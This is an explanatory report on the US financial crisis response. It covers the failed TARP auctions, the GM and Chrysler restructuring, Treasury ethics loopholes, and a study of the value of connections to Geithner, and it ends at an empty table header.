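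The main problem was money, because officials thought they needed at least $200 billion to make a difference. Congress had divided TARP into two halves, and the Treasury had allocated $250 billion of the first $350 billion to the bank program and $40 billion to AIG. Officials doubted that Congress would release the second half, and Paulson wanted to save the remaining $60 billion for further emergencies.

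The auctions would also have been slow. The first, in early December, might have bought a few hundred million dollars of securities while the staff learned the system. Purchases would then probably have stayed at $5 billion to $10 billion a month. At that rate, $200 billion would have taken 20 to 40 months to spend.

Congress had made the auction harder to design by requiring banks to hand over warrants. A security worth $10 with a $2 warrant would sell for $12, but the warrants were on the selling banks, so their value varied from bank to bank. Two banks offering an identical security would therefore be offering different packages, and the auction could not compare their bids directly. The Treasury also needed software to detect when a bank and its subsidiaries had together sold enough to trigger the law's limits on executive pay.

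The auctions also had administrative problems. According to Swagel, staff at the outside firm hired to run them did not seem to understand how much the format mattered, though he concedes that the Treasury gave the firm mixed signals. Some officials feared that low auction prices would make other companies look insolvent. Swagel thought the Treasury could prevent that by adjusting how much of each security it bought, but this required experiments and more time.

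At the discussion of Swagel's paper, the economist Caroline Hoxby suspected that the Treasury had worried too much about paying exactly the right price. She argued that even if it had paid 76 cents for something worth 38, the loss would at least have been visible, unlike the cost of many other rescue measures. Swagel partly agrees, writing that selling insurance too cheaply is economically similar to overpaying for assets but much harder for the public to see.

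### Klemperer's auction for the Bank of England

Paul Klemperer, an Oxford economist, designed an auction that the Bank of England adopted. Klemperer (2010) writes that he devised it after the 2007 run on Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, to help the Bank deal with the credit crunch. *A New Auction for Substitutes* (Klemperer 2008) dates the design to late 2007 and early 2008, months before TARP existed.

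The Bank of England wanted to lend to banks against collateral of varying quality. If it held separate auctions for loans against strong and weak collateral, it would have to decide in advance how much to lend in each, and banks would have to guess which to enter. In Klemperer's product-mix auction, a bank submits one sealed bid with alternatives, such as 5 percent interest for a loan against weak collateral or 4 percent against strong. The central bank states how the mix of loans it will make depends on the gap between the two interest rates. The auction then finds the rates that balance supply and demand, and each successful bank gets whichever loan is the better deal for it at those rates.

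According to the University of Oxford's *Product-Mix Auction Design*, the product-mix auction became the basis of the Bank of England's Indexed Long-Term Repo, a regular facility for lending to banks against collateral. Klemperer thought a similar design would have been useful for TARP, and wrote in 2010 that the Treasury had planned to use a related one.

The Bank of England's task was easier than the Treasury's in several ways. It was lending money it expected to get back, so mispricing a security mattered less than it would to a buyer. It did not have to attach warrants to every transaction. It could also use the auction repeatedly, which justified developing it. Klemperer had been advising the Bank since the autumn of 2007, while Ausubel and Cramton published their plan about three weeks before the Treasury gave up on auctions.

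### The economists and lawyers who came in 2009

Jeremy Stein, a finance economist at Harvard, joined the Obama administration in February 2009. He worked until July as a senior adviser to the Treasury secretary and on the staff of the National Economic Council, the White House office that coordinates economic policy. Academics can often take short government posts like this because their universities will hold their jobs. An adviser in such a post doesn't sign contracts or run a program, so Stein's contribution is difficult to separate from the rest of the team's.

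Henry Hu, a law professor at the University of Texas who studied derivatives, had a more visible job. In September 2009 the SEC made him the first head of its new Division of Risk, Strategy, and Financial Innovation, which combined the agency's economists and risk analysts. It was the SEC's first new division since 1972. Hu recruited academics and people from the industry, including Richard Bookstaber, who had managed risk at investment banks and hedge funds, and Gregg Berman, who came from RiskMetrics, a firm that sold risk-measurement tools. Berman later helped lead the SEC's investigation of the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

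Hu returned to Texas in 2011, but the SEC kept the division and later renamed it the Division of Economic and Risk Analysis. The division arrived too late to help with the panic, but it meant the agency would have its own specialists before the next one.

### Whether academics had fewer conflicts

Professors who advised the government were less likely than bankers to have spent their careers at a firm it was rescuing. Some were also unpaid. Klemperer discloses in *Product-Mix Auctions* that he advised both the Bank of England and the US Treasury without pay. But an unpaid academic can still have a conflict of interest through consulting clients, directorships or investments that nobody asks about. Like Jester, who was a contractor, a professor who advises informally without a government appointment would generally fall outside section 208.

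Jessica Carrick-Hagenbarth and Gerald Epstein, economists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, looked for such ties among 19 academic financial economists who belonged to one of two groups that had proposed financial reforms after the crisis. Their 2012 paper, *Dangerous Interconnectedness*, reports that most of the 19 had worked with private financial institutions but usually gave only their university positions when they published research or spoke to the media.

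The study shows that these economists had ties to the industry and rarely mentioned them. It does not show that the ties changed their advice, and a sample of 19 prominent reformers cannot represent the profession. Some contact with the industry is useful, for the same reason that the Treasury hired bankers. This is a good reason to let economists consult, but it does not justify omitting that work from their biographies.

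The American Economic Association tightened its disclosure rules in January 2012, after about 300 economists signed a letter calling for an ethics code. Authors who submit papers to its journals must name any interested party that has paid them at least $10,000 in total over the previous three years. They must also disclose relevant positions, such as directorships, even if unpaid. The association only urges its members to make the same disclosures in newspaper articles, broadcasts and testimony to Congress, where economists argued about much of the bailout.

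## The team that restructured General Motors and Chrysler

The car rescue required people who had bought and reorganized failing companies, whereas the auctions had required economists. By December 2008 General Motors (GM) and Chrysler could no longer borrow what they needed to operate, and the Senate had blocked a bill to lend them $14 billion. The Bush administration then agreed to lend them $17.4 billion from TARP. By 23 January 2009 the Treasury had put $19.5 billion into its car program, according to Dodaro, including money for GMAC, GM's finance company. GM and Chrysler had until 17 February to show how they could become profitable and repay their loans, and the Obama administration had to judge their plans.

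### A dozen financiers and no car executives

Obama created a cabinet-level task force under Geithner and Lawrence Summers, the director of the National Economic Council, rather than appointing a single "car czar". A small team at the Treasury did the detailed work. RealClearMarkets' *Steven Rattner and the Rescue of GM* (2010) puts the team at about a dozen people, some in their twenties. Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Steven Rattner* (2011) gives the number as 14.

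Steven Rattner led the team as a counselor to Geithner. He had been a New York Times journalist and a banker at Lazard Frères before he co-founded the private equity firm Quadrangle in 2000. He stepped down from Quadrangle to take the job, according to International Business Times' *Rattner to become adviser on autos*. Ron Bloom, also a former investment banker, had spent much of his career advising unions on restructurings, especially in the steel industry. Harry Wilson had invested in troubled companies at a hedge fund, and Matthew Feldman, a bankruptcy lawyer, ran the legal work. Brian Deese, who was 31 and had not finished law school, had worked on the car companies since the presidential transition.

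Wilson recruited much of the staff by emailing his professional contacts. Hundreds of résumés came in, and the team finished hiring in a couple of weeks, according to Rattner's *The auto bailout how we did it* (2009). The TARP office, which needed many more people, took months to fill its posts. But Wilson was an investor, and the people he recruited through his contacts mostly came from finance too. None of the team's leaders had worked for a carmaker. Two members, aged 32 and 26, negotiated with Chrysler's executives.

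At *On the Road Again?*, a public discussion of the rescue held by the Brookings Institution in 2009, Rattner admitted that he had arrived with "absolutely no experience in the automobile sector". He thought 26 years of studying companies had prepared him for the work. WardsAuto reported that when he was asked why the team had no "car guys", he recalled that three car guys had flown to Washington by private jet to ask for $25 billion, while the rescue eventually took $82 billion.

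That reply shows that the industry's executives had misjudged their finances, but the team could still have benefited from someone who knew how people choose cars. Emptywheel's critical blog post *Rattner's Bailout* described the rescue as the least bad solution but expressed doubt that Rattner fully understood the market. The team did consult industry experts and hired financial advisers to test the companies' forecasts. Rattner also told the Brookings Institution audience that he felt most comfortable judging GM's finance department and left product development to others.

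### Rejecting the February plans

The team took about six weeks to review the plans. Like an investor, it asked whether each company could generate cash and earn an adequate return over a normal business cycle. The Congressional Oversight Panel's *The Use of TARP Funds in the Support and Reorganization* (2009) describes the review. GM's market share had been falling 0.7 percent a year for 30 years, but its plan assumed a decline of only 0.3 percent a year through 2014. GM also had too many weak dealers and an unprofitable European business, and it depended heavily on sport utility vehicles, which would hurt it if fuel prices rose. To cover its growing obligations to retirees, GM would have had to sell almost a million more cars in both 2013 and 2014.

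Rattner said in Michigan Public's *Inside Obama's Auto Industry Overhaul* (2010) that GM did not know how much cash it had. Under the Bush administration's loans, the Treasury had to approve any unusual GM transaction above $100 million, and GM's requests included little analysis to justify the spending. Jaffe (2009), *Administration 'Shocked' By GM & Chrysler's Condition Last Spring*, quotes Rattner as writing that GM's finances and Chrysler's lack of new cars made the case for a bailout "weak". He was worried about the damage that the companies' collapse would do to the suppliers and finance companies around them.

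On 30 March Obama announced that neither plan was good enough. GM got 60 days to write a tougher one and Chrysler got 30 days to find a partner.

GM's eventual plan closed more factories, dropped the Pontiac brand and cut more office jobs. Rattner said it reduced debt-related liabilities from $120 billion to $55 billion and annual North American costs by $8 billion. GM had needed industry-wide US sales of 16.5 million vehicles a year to break even, and now it needed 10 million. Forecasters expected roughly that many sales in 2009, so GM could survive without a recovery. The team left electric cars out of its five-year profit forecasts.

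### The narrow decision to save Chrysler

The team quickly concluded that the country could not do without GM. Chrysler was much smaller, had a lot of debt and sold mainly in North America. The product-testing magazine Consumer Reports recommended none of its cars.

Austan Goolsbee, a University of Chicago economist who advised Obama, argued for letting Chrysler fail. Its best products were Jeeps, minivans and trucks, and he thought many of their buyers would probably turn to Ford or GM. Those companies would then hire more workers, offsetting some of the job losses, and GM would need less government money.

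Rattner, Geithner and Summers thought the argument was more right than wrong. But it was about the long run, and a liquidation could immediately cost 300,000 jobs in the worst recession since the 1930s. "None of us were brave enough," Rattner said in *Inside the Chrysler, GM rescues*, a Detroit News report. The three men recommended rescuing Chrysler if it could ally with a stronger company.

Fiat was the only candidate for a partnership with Chrysler, as Nissan and GM had both refused to merge with it after talks. Fiat offered the small cars and efficient engines that Chrysler needed to meet fuel standards, but it still had to agree on terms with the United Auto Workers (UAW). Knowledge at Wharton describes those talks as tense. On 26 March Obama agreed to support Chrysler if it could form the alliance on sensible terms. Rattner had told him that such deals had a fifty-fifty chance, according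 to Institutional Investor's *Banker Tells Obama*.

The team could use its restructuring expertise to estimate what Chrysler was worth, but the president decided whether to risk 300,000 jobs during a recession, because that was a political judgment.

### Replacing GM's chief executive

In *Steven Rattner*, an extract from his Fortune article, Rattner (2009) describes GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, as likable and dedicated. But Wagoner's team blamed GM's troubles mostly on the financial crisis, oil prices, exchange rates and the union. The company had gone through $21 billion in twelve months, then $13 billion more between January and March 2009. In mid-March Wagoner told Rattner that he would leave if that would help save the company, though neither he nor his board thought it would.

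Rattner met Wagoner's deputy, Fritz Henderson, the next day. Rattner worried that another GM lifer would not change the company enough, but he worried more about finding a first-rate outsider during the crisis. Geithner and Summers recommended that Henderson become interim chief executive, that at least half of the board be replaced, and that an outsider become chairman. Obama agreed, and Wagoner left. The new board pushed Henderson out that December, which suggests Rattner was right to worry about promoting an insider.

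Some people objected to the government removing a company's chief executive. Rattner replied that private investors often demand new management before they put money into a failing business. The Treasury had not demanded new management at the nine banks that took its capital in October 2008. The oversight panel noted that the Treasury gave banks money without reviewing their business plans, while it made the carmakers' shareholders give up their stakes.

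The team's private equity background probably explains some of this difference, but so does bargaining power. The Treasury needed healthy banks to join a program they could refuse, whereas GM and Chrysler had no other source of money.

### How the section 363 sales worked

In an ordinary Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a company keeps operating while it negotiates a plan to reduce its debts. Creditors vote on the plan in groups. A group accepts if more than half of its creditors, holding at least two-thirds of its debt, vote in favor. If a group rejects the plan, the "absolute priority rule" generally bars anyone ranking below it from receiving anything until it is paid in full. These protections take time. Delphi, a parts maker GM had once owned, had been in bankruptcy for more than three years, and the team feared that nobody would buy a car from a company in that position.

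Section 363 of the bankruptcy code lets a company sell assets before creditors vote on a plan. Companies had increasingly used it to sell almost their whole business. For GM and Chrysler it worked like this:

1. The old company filed for bankruptcy, and the Treasury lent it money to keep operating. New lenders rank ahead of most old ones, and they can set conditions, because the company would close without them.
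2. A newly formed company offered to buy the factories, brands and other useful assets. It chose which contracts and debts to take on.
3. Creditors could object, and a judge decided whether to approve the sale.
4. The new company began business without the old debts it had not accepted. The old company kept the unwanted assets and distributed what the buyer had paid among its creditors.

The new Chrysler paid $2 billion in cash. At GM, the US and Canadian governments paid mainly by canceling about $45 billion that the old GM owed them, and the old GM also received shares in the new one. Chrysler filed for bankruptcy on 30 April, and its sale closed 42 days later. GM filed on 1 June, and the court approved its sale on 5 July.

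This procedure already existed, and the team turned down suggestions to ask Congress for a special bankruptcy law. Its skill lay in using existing law quickly on companies of this size and in dealing with the practical risks. For example, the government guaranteed warranties on new GM and Chrysler cars so that customers would keep buying them. It also offered, for a fee, to guarantee what the two companies owed their suppliers.

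A credible threat of bankruptcy also helped the team negotiate. Chrysler's secured lenders, who had claims on its factories and other property, had demanded full repayment of their $6.9 billion. Their debt was trading at about 15 cents on the dollar, and Chrysler estimated that a liquidation would raise about $1 billion. Rattner said the lenders' tone changed as soon as Obama announced that he would accept bankruptcy. The New York Fed had lacked a credible threat of bankruptcy when it negotiated with AIG's counterparties.

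A group holding 30 percent of the secured debt still refused the Treasury's $2 billion offer, so Chrysler filed for bankruptcy. The table shows the results, using the oversight panel's figures. The Chrysler percentages assume that Fiat earned all the shares it could.

| Group | Chrysler | GM |
|---|---|---|
| Secured lenders other than governments | $2 billion for $6.9 billion of debt | Full payment of about $6 billion |
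| UAW retiree health trust | 55% of the shares and a $4.6 billion note, for a claim of $8 billion | 17.5% of the shares, warrants for 2.5%, a $2.5 billion note and $6.5 billion of preferred stock, for a claim of $20.6 billion |
| Bondholders and other unsecured creditors of the old company | Nothing from the sale price | 10% of the shares and warrants for another 15% |
| US Treasury | About 8% of the shares, plus debt | About 61% of the shares, plus debt and preferred stock |
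| Canada and Ontario | 2% of the shares, plus debt | About 12% of the shares, plus debt and preferred stock |
| Fiat | 35% of the shares, of which 20% came at once | None |
| Old shareholders | Nothing | Nothing |

### Did the union jump the queue?

The UAW trust paid for retirees' health care. Its claim on Chrysler was unsecured, so it ranked below the secured lenders, yet it recovered a larger share of what it was owed than they did. Three Indiana state pension funds, which held some of the secured debt, argued in court that the sale broke the priority rules and that a slower sale or a liquidation could have raised more.

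Rattner answered that the lenders had received about twice the liquidation value and that a smaller payment to the trust would not have given them more. The trust's note and shares came from the new company, which needed its workers to build cars. The company also paid suppliers and honored customers' warranties in full, though suppliers and customers also ranked below the lenders. Rattner said that buyers in steel bankruptcies had often treated creditors unequally for the same reason, and that the White House had never asked the team to favor anyone.

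The bankruptcy court and an appeals court approved the sale. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2009) said in a press release that claims that the government had overturned the legal priorities were "overblown and inaccurate".

The critics still had a good argument about the process. Law professors Mark Roe of Harvard and David Skeel of the University of Pennsylvania objected that the bidding rules favored buyers who would accept the deal with the union. The sale therefore never properly tested whether someone would pay more for Chrysler without that deal. Holders of 92 percent of the secured debt did not oppose the sale in court, but they included JPMorgan, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had all received TARP money. Those banks may have accepted because the price was fair, or because they did not want to fight the government. In December 2009 the Supreme Court set aside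 the appeals court's ruling because the sale had already closed, so the ruling is not a binding precedent.

Another buyer was unlikely to appear, because credit markets were barely working and Chrysler had already spent two years looking for partners. Chrysler's lenders probably got at least what their collateral was worth. GM's secured lenders, whose collateral did cover their loans, got all their money back, which is evidence against the idea that the team simply ignored secured creditors.

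GM's bondholders had a different complaint, that the union trust recovered more than they did even though both were unsecured. The trust's note and preferred stock had a face value of $9 billion, or 44 percent of its claim, before counting any common stock. GM's advisers valued the shares and warrants left for the old company's creditors at $7.4 billion to $9.8 billion. Even if the bondholders had received all of that, they would have recovered at most 36 percent of the $27.1 billion they were owed. The new GM had a commercial reason to pay its workers' trust more, but the government also owned most of its shares.

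### Dealers and Delphi's pensioners

Chrysler closed 789 of its nearly 3,200 dealerships, which together employed more than 40,000 people. GM had planned to close about 300 a year until 2014 but sped up the closures after the team rejected its plan. State laws normally let a carmaker end a dealer's contract only for good cause, but bankruptcy let GM and Chrysler avoid these limits.

The companies argued that with fewer dealers, each would sell more cars and could afford to improve its showroom. Chrysler sold fewer cars to American consumers than Toyota but had many more dealers. However, dealers usually buy their cars from the manufacturer and pay for their own buildings, so it was less clear how much a manufacturer would save by closing dealerships quickly.

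In July 2010 Barofsky, the TARP inspector general, criticized the team for encouraging rapid dealership closures without enough evidence that they were necessary or enough thought about the jobs at stake. The Treasury replied that both companies would have failed without restructuring, which would have put every dealer at risk. Rattner said the companies, not the government, had made these decisions.

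GM chose which dealers to close, but the team influenced how quickly it closed them. The team had cited GM's weak dealers as a reason to reject the company's plan, and GM could not survive without the team's approval. Congress later gave the closed dealers a right to arbitration, and GM took hundreds of them back. This suggests that some closures had been unnecessary, though GM was also under political pressure to reinstate dealers.

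The team overlooked the political importance of dealers. An investor looking at GM would see too many outlets, while a member of Congress would see local employers in every district. The Treasury had also never ranked its goals. The oversight panel noted that officials had variously said they wanted to save jobs, protect the economy, preserve American manufacturing and get taxpayers' money back. Closing dealerships quickly might have helped recover taxpayers' money, but not save jobs.

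The treatment of Delphi's pensioners raised a similar problem. The government's pension insurer, which limits what it pays, took over Delphi's pension plans. The new GM made up the difference for many retired union workers. About 20,000 salaried retirees, who had no union, got no such help, and some lost a large part of their pensions.

GM had promised the union members this protection in 1999, when it separated from Delphi, and it still needed the UAW's cooperation. The salaried retirees had no comparable promise and could not halt production at GM's factories. In 2013 the inspector general's office found that the auto team had gone beyond an adviser's role, though it had not directly ordered GM to pay the union retirees. The office also found that GM was not free to decide alone, because the Treasury controlled its funding.

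The team had a sound commercial reason to keep the promise made to the union. But a government also has to explain to citizens why people who worked for the same company got different pensions, and a public official gives a poor explanation by saying that some of them had less bargaining power.

### What the rescue cost

The Treasury sold the last of its car-related investments in December 2014. It had spent $79.7 billion and recovered about $70.4 billion, a loss of about $9.3 billion. It lost more than $10 billion on GM and about $1.3 billion on Chrysler, but gained about $2.4 billion on GMAC, which had become Ally Financial. The Congressional Budget Office estimates the cost at about $12 billion because it also accounts for interest and risk. Some accounts give larger spending totals of $82 billion or $85 billion because they include money that the Treasury set aside but did not spend.

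This was far better than expected. In 2009 the Congressional Budget Office had estimated a loss of $40 billion, according to Auto Remarketing's *Congressional Panel*. The team deserves some of the credit because it cut GM's costs so much. Much of the rest is due to the recovery in car sales, which exceeded 16 million by 2014.

How many jobs the rescue saved depends on what would have happened without it. The Bush White House estimated that the failure of the American carmakers would cost about 1.1 million jobs, including those at suppliers and dealers. Speaking later at Stanford, Rattner referred to "a couple million people out of work." The White House estimate covered only the near term, so it did not allow for surviving carmakers eventually hiring more people to meet demand, as Goolsbee expected in Chrysler's case. But Ford and foreign-owned factories used many of the same suppliers, so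 their production could also have stopped if those suppliers had failed.

The number of jobs the rescue saved also depends on whether a private lender would have financed the bankruptcies. In early 2009 this was very unlikely, because GM alone needed $30.1 billion from the Treasury for its bankruptcy and few banks were willing to lend even to healthy companies. A rescue in a normal credit market would save far fewer jobs, since private lenders would be more likely to provide the financing.

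Goolsbee and Alan Krueger, who was the Treasury's chief economist during the rescue, reviewed these decisions in *A Retrospective Look at Rescuing and Restructuring General Motors and Chrysler* (2015) and concluded that the rescue had succeeded. They were judging a policy they had helped to make, though Goolsbee's favorable judgment is more credible because he had argued against saving Chrysler. The Economic Policy Institute praised their analysis in *By Saving Billions in Retiree Health and Pension Benefits* but said it understated the rescue's value, because the rescue had also preserved billions of dollars in benefits for retirees.

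The oversight panel warned that large manufacturers and their lenders may now take more risks because they expect the government to rescue them. None of these figures include the harm this could cause.

### The investigation of Rattner's firm

In April 2009, about two weeks before Chrysler filed for bankruptcy, newspapers connected Rattner to an investigation of New York State's pension fund. The SEC and Andrew Cuomo, the state's attorney general, were examining whether investment firms had made payments to win the fund's business. Quadrangle had paid more than $1 million in fees to a political adviser of the state official who controlled the fund. One of its affiliates had agreed to distribute a low-budget film connected to the family of the fund's chief investment officer. The SEC alleged that Rattner had arranged both deals to win investments from the fund.

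Quadrangle settled in April 2010 for $12 million and publicly condemned Rattner's conduct. That November Rattner agreed to pay the SEC $6.2 million and accepted a two-year ban from working for investment advisers and brokers. Cuomo sued him the same day for $26 million. They settled in December for $10 million and a five-year ban on appearing before public pension funds in New York. Rattner did not admit wrongdoing in either settlement.

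The Treasury said Rattner had told officials about the investigation before they appointed him. They had to decide whether to hire him without knowing how it would end, and the last settlement came almost two years later. The usual conflict-of-interest checks were little help because they cover what a recruit owns and which companies could benefit from his decisions, while the investigation concerned how Rattner had won business in the past.

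If officials had waited for the investigators, they would have had to do without Rattner for the whole rescue. They could have made Bloom the leader from the start and either used Rattner as an adviser or left him out. Bloom was already a senior member of the team, and he took over when Rattner left on 13 July, eight days after the court approved GM's sale.

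## Geithner's advisers and the market value of knowing him

Rattner was one of several counselors Geithner relied on in 2009. The others dealt mainly with the banks. Most came from finance and had not faced Senate confirmation, so people suspected, as they had with Paulson, that his staff would help the firms they knew. Investors seem to have expected something similar before Geithner took office. *The value of connections in turbulent times* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) found that shares in financial firms with ties to him rose unusually fast when investors learned he would be Treasury secretary.

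### The counselors

The Senate confirmed Geithner on 26 January 2009, but he had few confirmed officials under him in the months that followed. His main adviser on the banks was Lee Sachs, who had spent more than a decade at Bear Stearns before joining the Clinton Treasury in 1998. The two became friends there and later competed together in a triathlon. According to The New Republic's *Sachs Appeal*, Sachs was among the first economic officials to join Obama's transition team, and a colleague called the team's crisis staff "shockingly skeletal". Geithner put Sachs in charge of the crisis response soon after Obama chose Geithner in November 2008.

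Most people who followed the Treasury expected Sachs to become under secretary for domestic finance, a post that requires Senate confirmation. In March he decided to remain a counselor, for personal reasons that the Treasury did not specify. He therefore had no confirmation hearing and did not report regularly to Congress. By the summer he had about six aides, most of them from Wall Street.

Columbia Journalism Review, quoting Bloomberg, named others in Geithner's inner circle. Lewis Alexander, another counselor, had been Citigroup's chief economist. Matthew Kabaker, a deputy assistant secretary, came from the private equity firm Blackstone. Mark Patterson, the chief of staff, had been a lobbyist for Goldman Sachs. Bloomberg also reported that most Senate-confirmed Treasury officials came from academia, law or other work outside Wall Street. The Senate had therefore mainly reviewed officials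 with less experience in the financial industry.

Patterson's and Kabaker's jobs had never required confirmation, and Sachs apparently made his own choice, so their appointments don't show that Geithner was avoiding the Senate. The counselors' finances were also less secret than Jester's had been. According to disclosure forms cited in a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, Sachs had received more than $3 million from Mariner Investment Group, a New York hedge fund. Gene Sperling, another adviser, had earned $887,727 from Goldman in a year.

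Geithner needed such people for the same reason as Paulson, because the Treasury still had few experts on financial markets.

### The asset plan and the stress tests

Sachs first had to revive the plan to buy troubled mortgage assets, which Paulson had dropped. Less than two weeks before Geithner's deadline in early February, Sachs's team decided that the government could not buy the assets alone, because it had no good way to set a price. The public would object if it paid too much, and no bank would sell if it paid too little. The team proposed that private investors put in money alongside the government, so that the investors would have a reason to price the assets carefully.

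Geithner announced only an outline of the plan on 10 February, and the Dow Jones share index fell almost 400 points. The plan became the Public-Private Investment Program. Acemoglu and colleagues explain in a 2013 working paper version of their study that the government offered investors loans they would not have to repay in full if the assets lost value. This raised the prices investors could afford to bid but weakened their reason to be careful.

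More than 100 firms applied to manage the investments, and the Treasury chose nine. The New Republic thought that whoever designed such a lucrative program should ideally face Senate scrutiny, though it noted that career staff had vetted the applicants and chosen the firms.

Meanwhile, the Federal Reserve was running its stress tests on 19 large institutions, and the Treasury offered to invest in those that needed more capital. Some of Obama's advisers doubted that this was enough. On 15 March they met for much of the afternoon and evening to debate whether to replace the Treasury's plan with something more aggressive. Sachs and Geithner warned that if the government took over a large bank, the staff might leave, and the government would be left with the losses and no way to earn revenue. By the end of the evening, the White House had almost decided to keep the plan.

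The Federal Reserve announced on 7 May that the tested institutions needed a total of $75 billion. They raised more than $65 billion from investors within a month. This supported Sachs's argument against nationalization, although investors may have bought partly because the Treasury had promised to support the banks. Sachs had not always taken the industry's side. In the Clinton Treasury, he had pushed to make banks trade derivatives through central clearinghouses, a proposal that the Federal Reserve and Congress opposed.

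### What the ethics pledge covered

On 21 January 2009 Obama signed *Executive Order 13490*, which required full-time political appointees to sign an ethics pledge. For two years, they could not work on a matter involving specific parties if one of those parties was a recent former employer or client. They also could not meet privately with that employer about their official duties. After leaving government, they could not lobby senior administration officials until the administration ended.

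The words "specific parties" greatly limited what the pledge covered. It would have kept someone who had just left Citigroup out of negotiations to rescue the bank, but probably not out of writing rules for all 19 institutions in the stress tests. The asset plan was also a general program until individual firms applied. Former bankers could therefore help design programs that affected their old employers, as long as they stayed out of decisions specifically about those employers.

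The pledge did not cover special government employees. The Office of Government Ethics advised in February 2009 that this group included temporary counselors waiting for Senate confirmation. Sachs may have been one until March, when he decided to stay a counselor. If so, the pledge did not apply to him while he was designing the asset plan, although the criminal conflict-of-interest law did.

Former lobbyists had to follow stricter rules. For two years they could not work on the issues they had lobbied on or join an agency they had lobbied. Officials could waive any part of the pledge in the public interest, and the order mentioned economic emergencies.

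Patterson was a registered lobbyist for Goldman until 11 April 2008, according to ABC News' *Another Lobbyist Headed Into Obama Administration* (2009). UPI (2009) reported that Geithner announced limits on lobbyists' influence and named Patterson chief of staff on the same day. Patterson never got a waiver, though many people assumed he would need one.

*Treasury's Lobbying Loopholes* (2010), a post on the legal blog Point of Order, explains how the Treasury managed this, using memos the blog obtained through a freedom of information request. Goldman's public filings listed the subjects on which it had lobbied, but the Treasury's lawyers drew up a shorter list of subjects for Patterson to avoid. For example, Goldman had reported lobbying on privately traded derivatives in general, but Patterson had to avoid only energy derivatives.

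Goldman's filings also indicated that Patterson had lobbied the Treasury in 2007, which would have barred him from working there. The lawyers decided that he had only given an "informational briefing" at a Treasury official's request. In March 2009 they added alternative energy tax credits to his list because he had "recently recalled" working on them.

Patterson's calendars for the first half of 2009 included meetings on the stress tests, the asset plan and the car rescue. On 4 June he attended a meeting about repaying TARP money, and Goldman repaid its $10 billion that month. Point of Order asked why the administration worried about a former lobbyist working on energy derivatives but not about him working on these matters. It also asked why the administration had to look for loopholes if it trusted Patterson to put the public first.

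The Treasury could have asked for a public-interest waiver, since this was the kind of emergency the order described. A waiver would have put the case for hiring Patterson in writing. Herbert Allison, the new head of TARP, did receive a waiver, which is listed in the Office of Government Ethics' *Executive Branch Agency Ethics Pledge Waivers*. In *Grassley Urges White House to make Transparent any Ethics Waivers and Recusals*, Senator Charles Grassley cited Patterson's recusal when he asked the White House to publish all its waivers and recusals.

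Melanie Sloan, who ran an ethics watchdog group, doubted that any list would work. "Goldman so permeates the markets, how can you separate them out?" she asked in NBC Miami's *What Ethics Rules?*.

### How to measure the value of a connection

Acemoglu and colleagues used an event study, which estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's share price. They measured how each firm's shares normally moved with the S&P 500 over 250 trading days, then used this relationship to predict the firm's return on the day of the news. The abnormal return is the difference between the actual and predicted returns.

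For example, suppose a bank's shares normally move 1.5 times as much as the market and rise 15 percent on a day when the market rises 6 percent:

abnormal return = 15% − (1.5 × 6%) = 6%

Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives a cumulative abnormal return.

The news of Geithner's nomination leaked at about 3 p.m. on Friday 21 November 2008, and Obama announced it on Monday. Acemoglu and colleagues studied the last hour of trading on Friday, all of Monday and the next nine trading days. Their sample was 603 banks and other financial firms listed on the New York Stock Exchange or NASDAQ.

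They measured connections to Geithner in three ways:

- **Meetings.** They searched his New York Fed calendar from January 2007 to January 2009 for each firm's executives. Citigroup had the most entries, with 34, while the rating agency Moody's had two.
- **Personal ties.** They looked for people at each firm who sat on the same nonprofit boards as Geithner or had another personal link to him. The head of American Express, for example, served with him on the board of an education charity. They found 52 such ties, to 21 firms.
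- **Location.** They counted the 45 firms based in New York City, whose executives were more likely to know him. This was the roughest measure.

Connected firms tended to be larger than unconnected ones, so in a simple comparison the effect of size could have been mistaken for the effect of knowing Geithner. Acemoglu and colleagues adjusted for size, profitability and debt. They also built a "synthetic" match for each connected firm, a weighted mix of unconnected firms whose shares had moved similarly over the previous year. If the connected firm then did better than its match, the connection might be the reason.

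To see whether chance could explain the gap, they repeated the calculation for 5,000 random groups of unconnected firms.

Firms connected to Geithner by the calendar measure gained 6.0 percent relative to their matches by the end of Monday and 12.4 percent after ten trading days. The gains were larger for firms that had met him more than twice. The cost of insuring connected firms' debt against default also fell, though data for this test were available for only 27 firms.

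These effects are large for the United States. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that found ties to Vice President Dick Cheney were worth nothing to companies. In Indonesia in the 1990s, ties to President Suharto accounted for about 23 percent of a connected firm's value.

### The tax reversal

On 13 January 2009, after the markets closed, the Senate Finance Committee revealed that Geithner had underpaid his taxes by more than $34,000 while he worked at the International Monetary Fund. If investors valued ties to him as Treasury secretary, firms with those ties should have lost value when his confirmation came into doubt.

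Over the next four trading days, firms that had met Geithner did 7.9 percentage points worse than unconnected firms. But on the fifth day, the Wall Street Journal predicted that the Senate would confirm him, and the connected firms outperformed the others.

The reversal is useful evidence because a general preference for large banks would not explain its timing. But it is weaker evidence than the November result. The 7.9-point gap is unadjusted, and the effect was smaller after accounting for how the shares normally moved with the market. Some regressions showed no clear loss. The government also rescued Bank of America during the same days, so Acemoglu and colleagues had to leave out the firms whose shares moved most closely with that bank's.

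### The Citigroup problem

On Sunday 23 November, between the leak of Geithner's nomination and the official announcement, the government rescued Citigroup with another $20 billion and a guarantee on its assets. Citigroup was the firm with the most ties to Geithner. When the shares of firms connected to him rose on Monday, investors could have been reacting to the rescue instead of the nomination.

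Acemoglu and colleagues dealt with this by removing the tenth of firms whose shares had moved most closely with Citigroup's since Lehman failed. The gains of 6 and 12 percent are for the remaining firms. They also found no significant gain for connected firms when the government rescued Bank of America in a similar way in January.

Only one hour of the period, the last hour of trading on Friday, came before the Citigroup rescue. In that hour, connected firms did slightly better than their synthetic matches. The difference was small enough to be chance, though some of the regressions found a significant gain. Investors probably needed more than an hour to react fully, particularly to a leak, but the large gains all come from days when they also knew about the rescue.

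Removing the Citigroup-like firms also left very few connected ones. After Acemoglu and colleagues adjusted for firms' finances, the sample contained 12 firms that had met Geithner and eight with personal ties to him. Some regression results weakened when they left out Blackstone alone, though the synthetic matching results did not. The ten-day figure is less reliable than Monday's because the ten-day test produced apparent effects more often on ordinary days.

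### Other explanations

Acemoglu and colleagues tested several other reasons why connected firms might have gained.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
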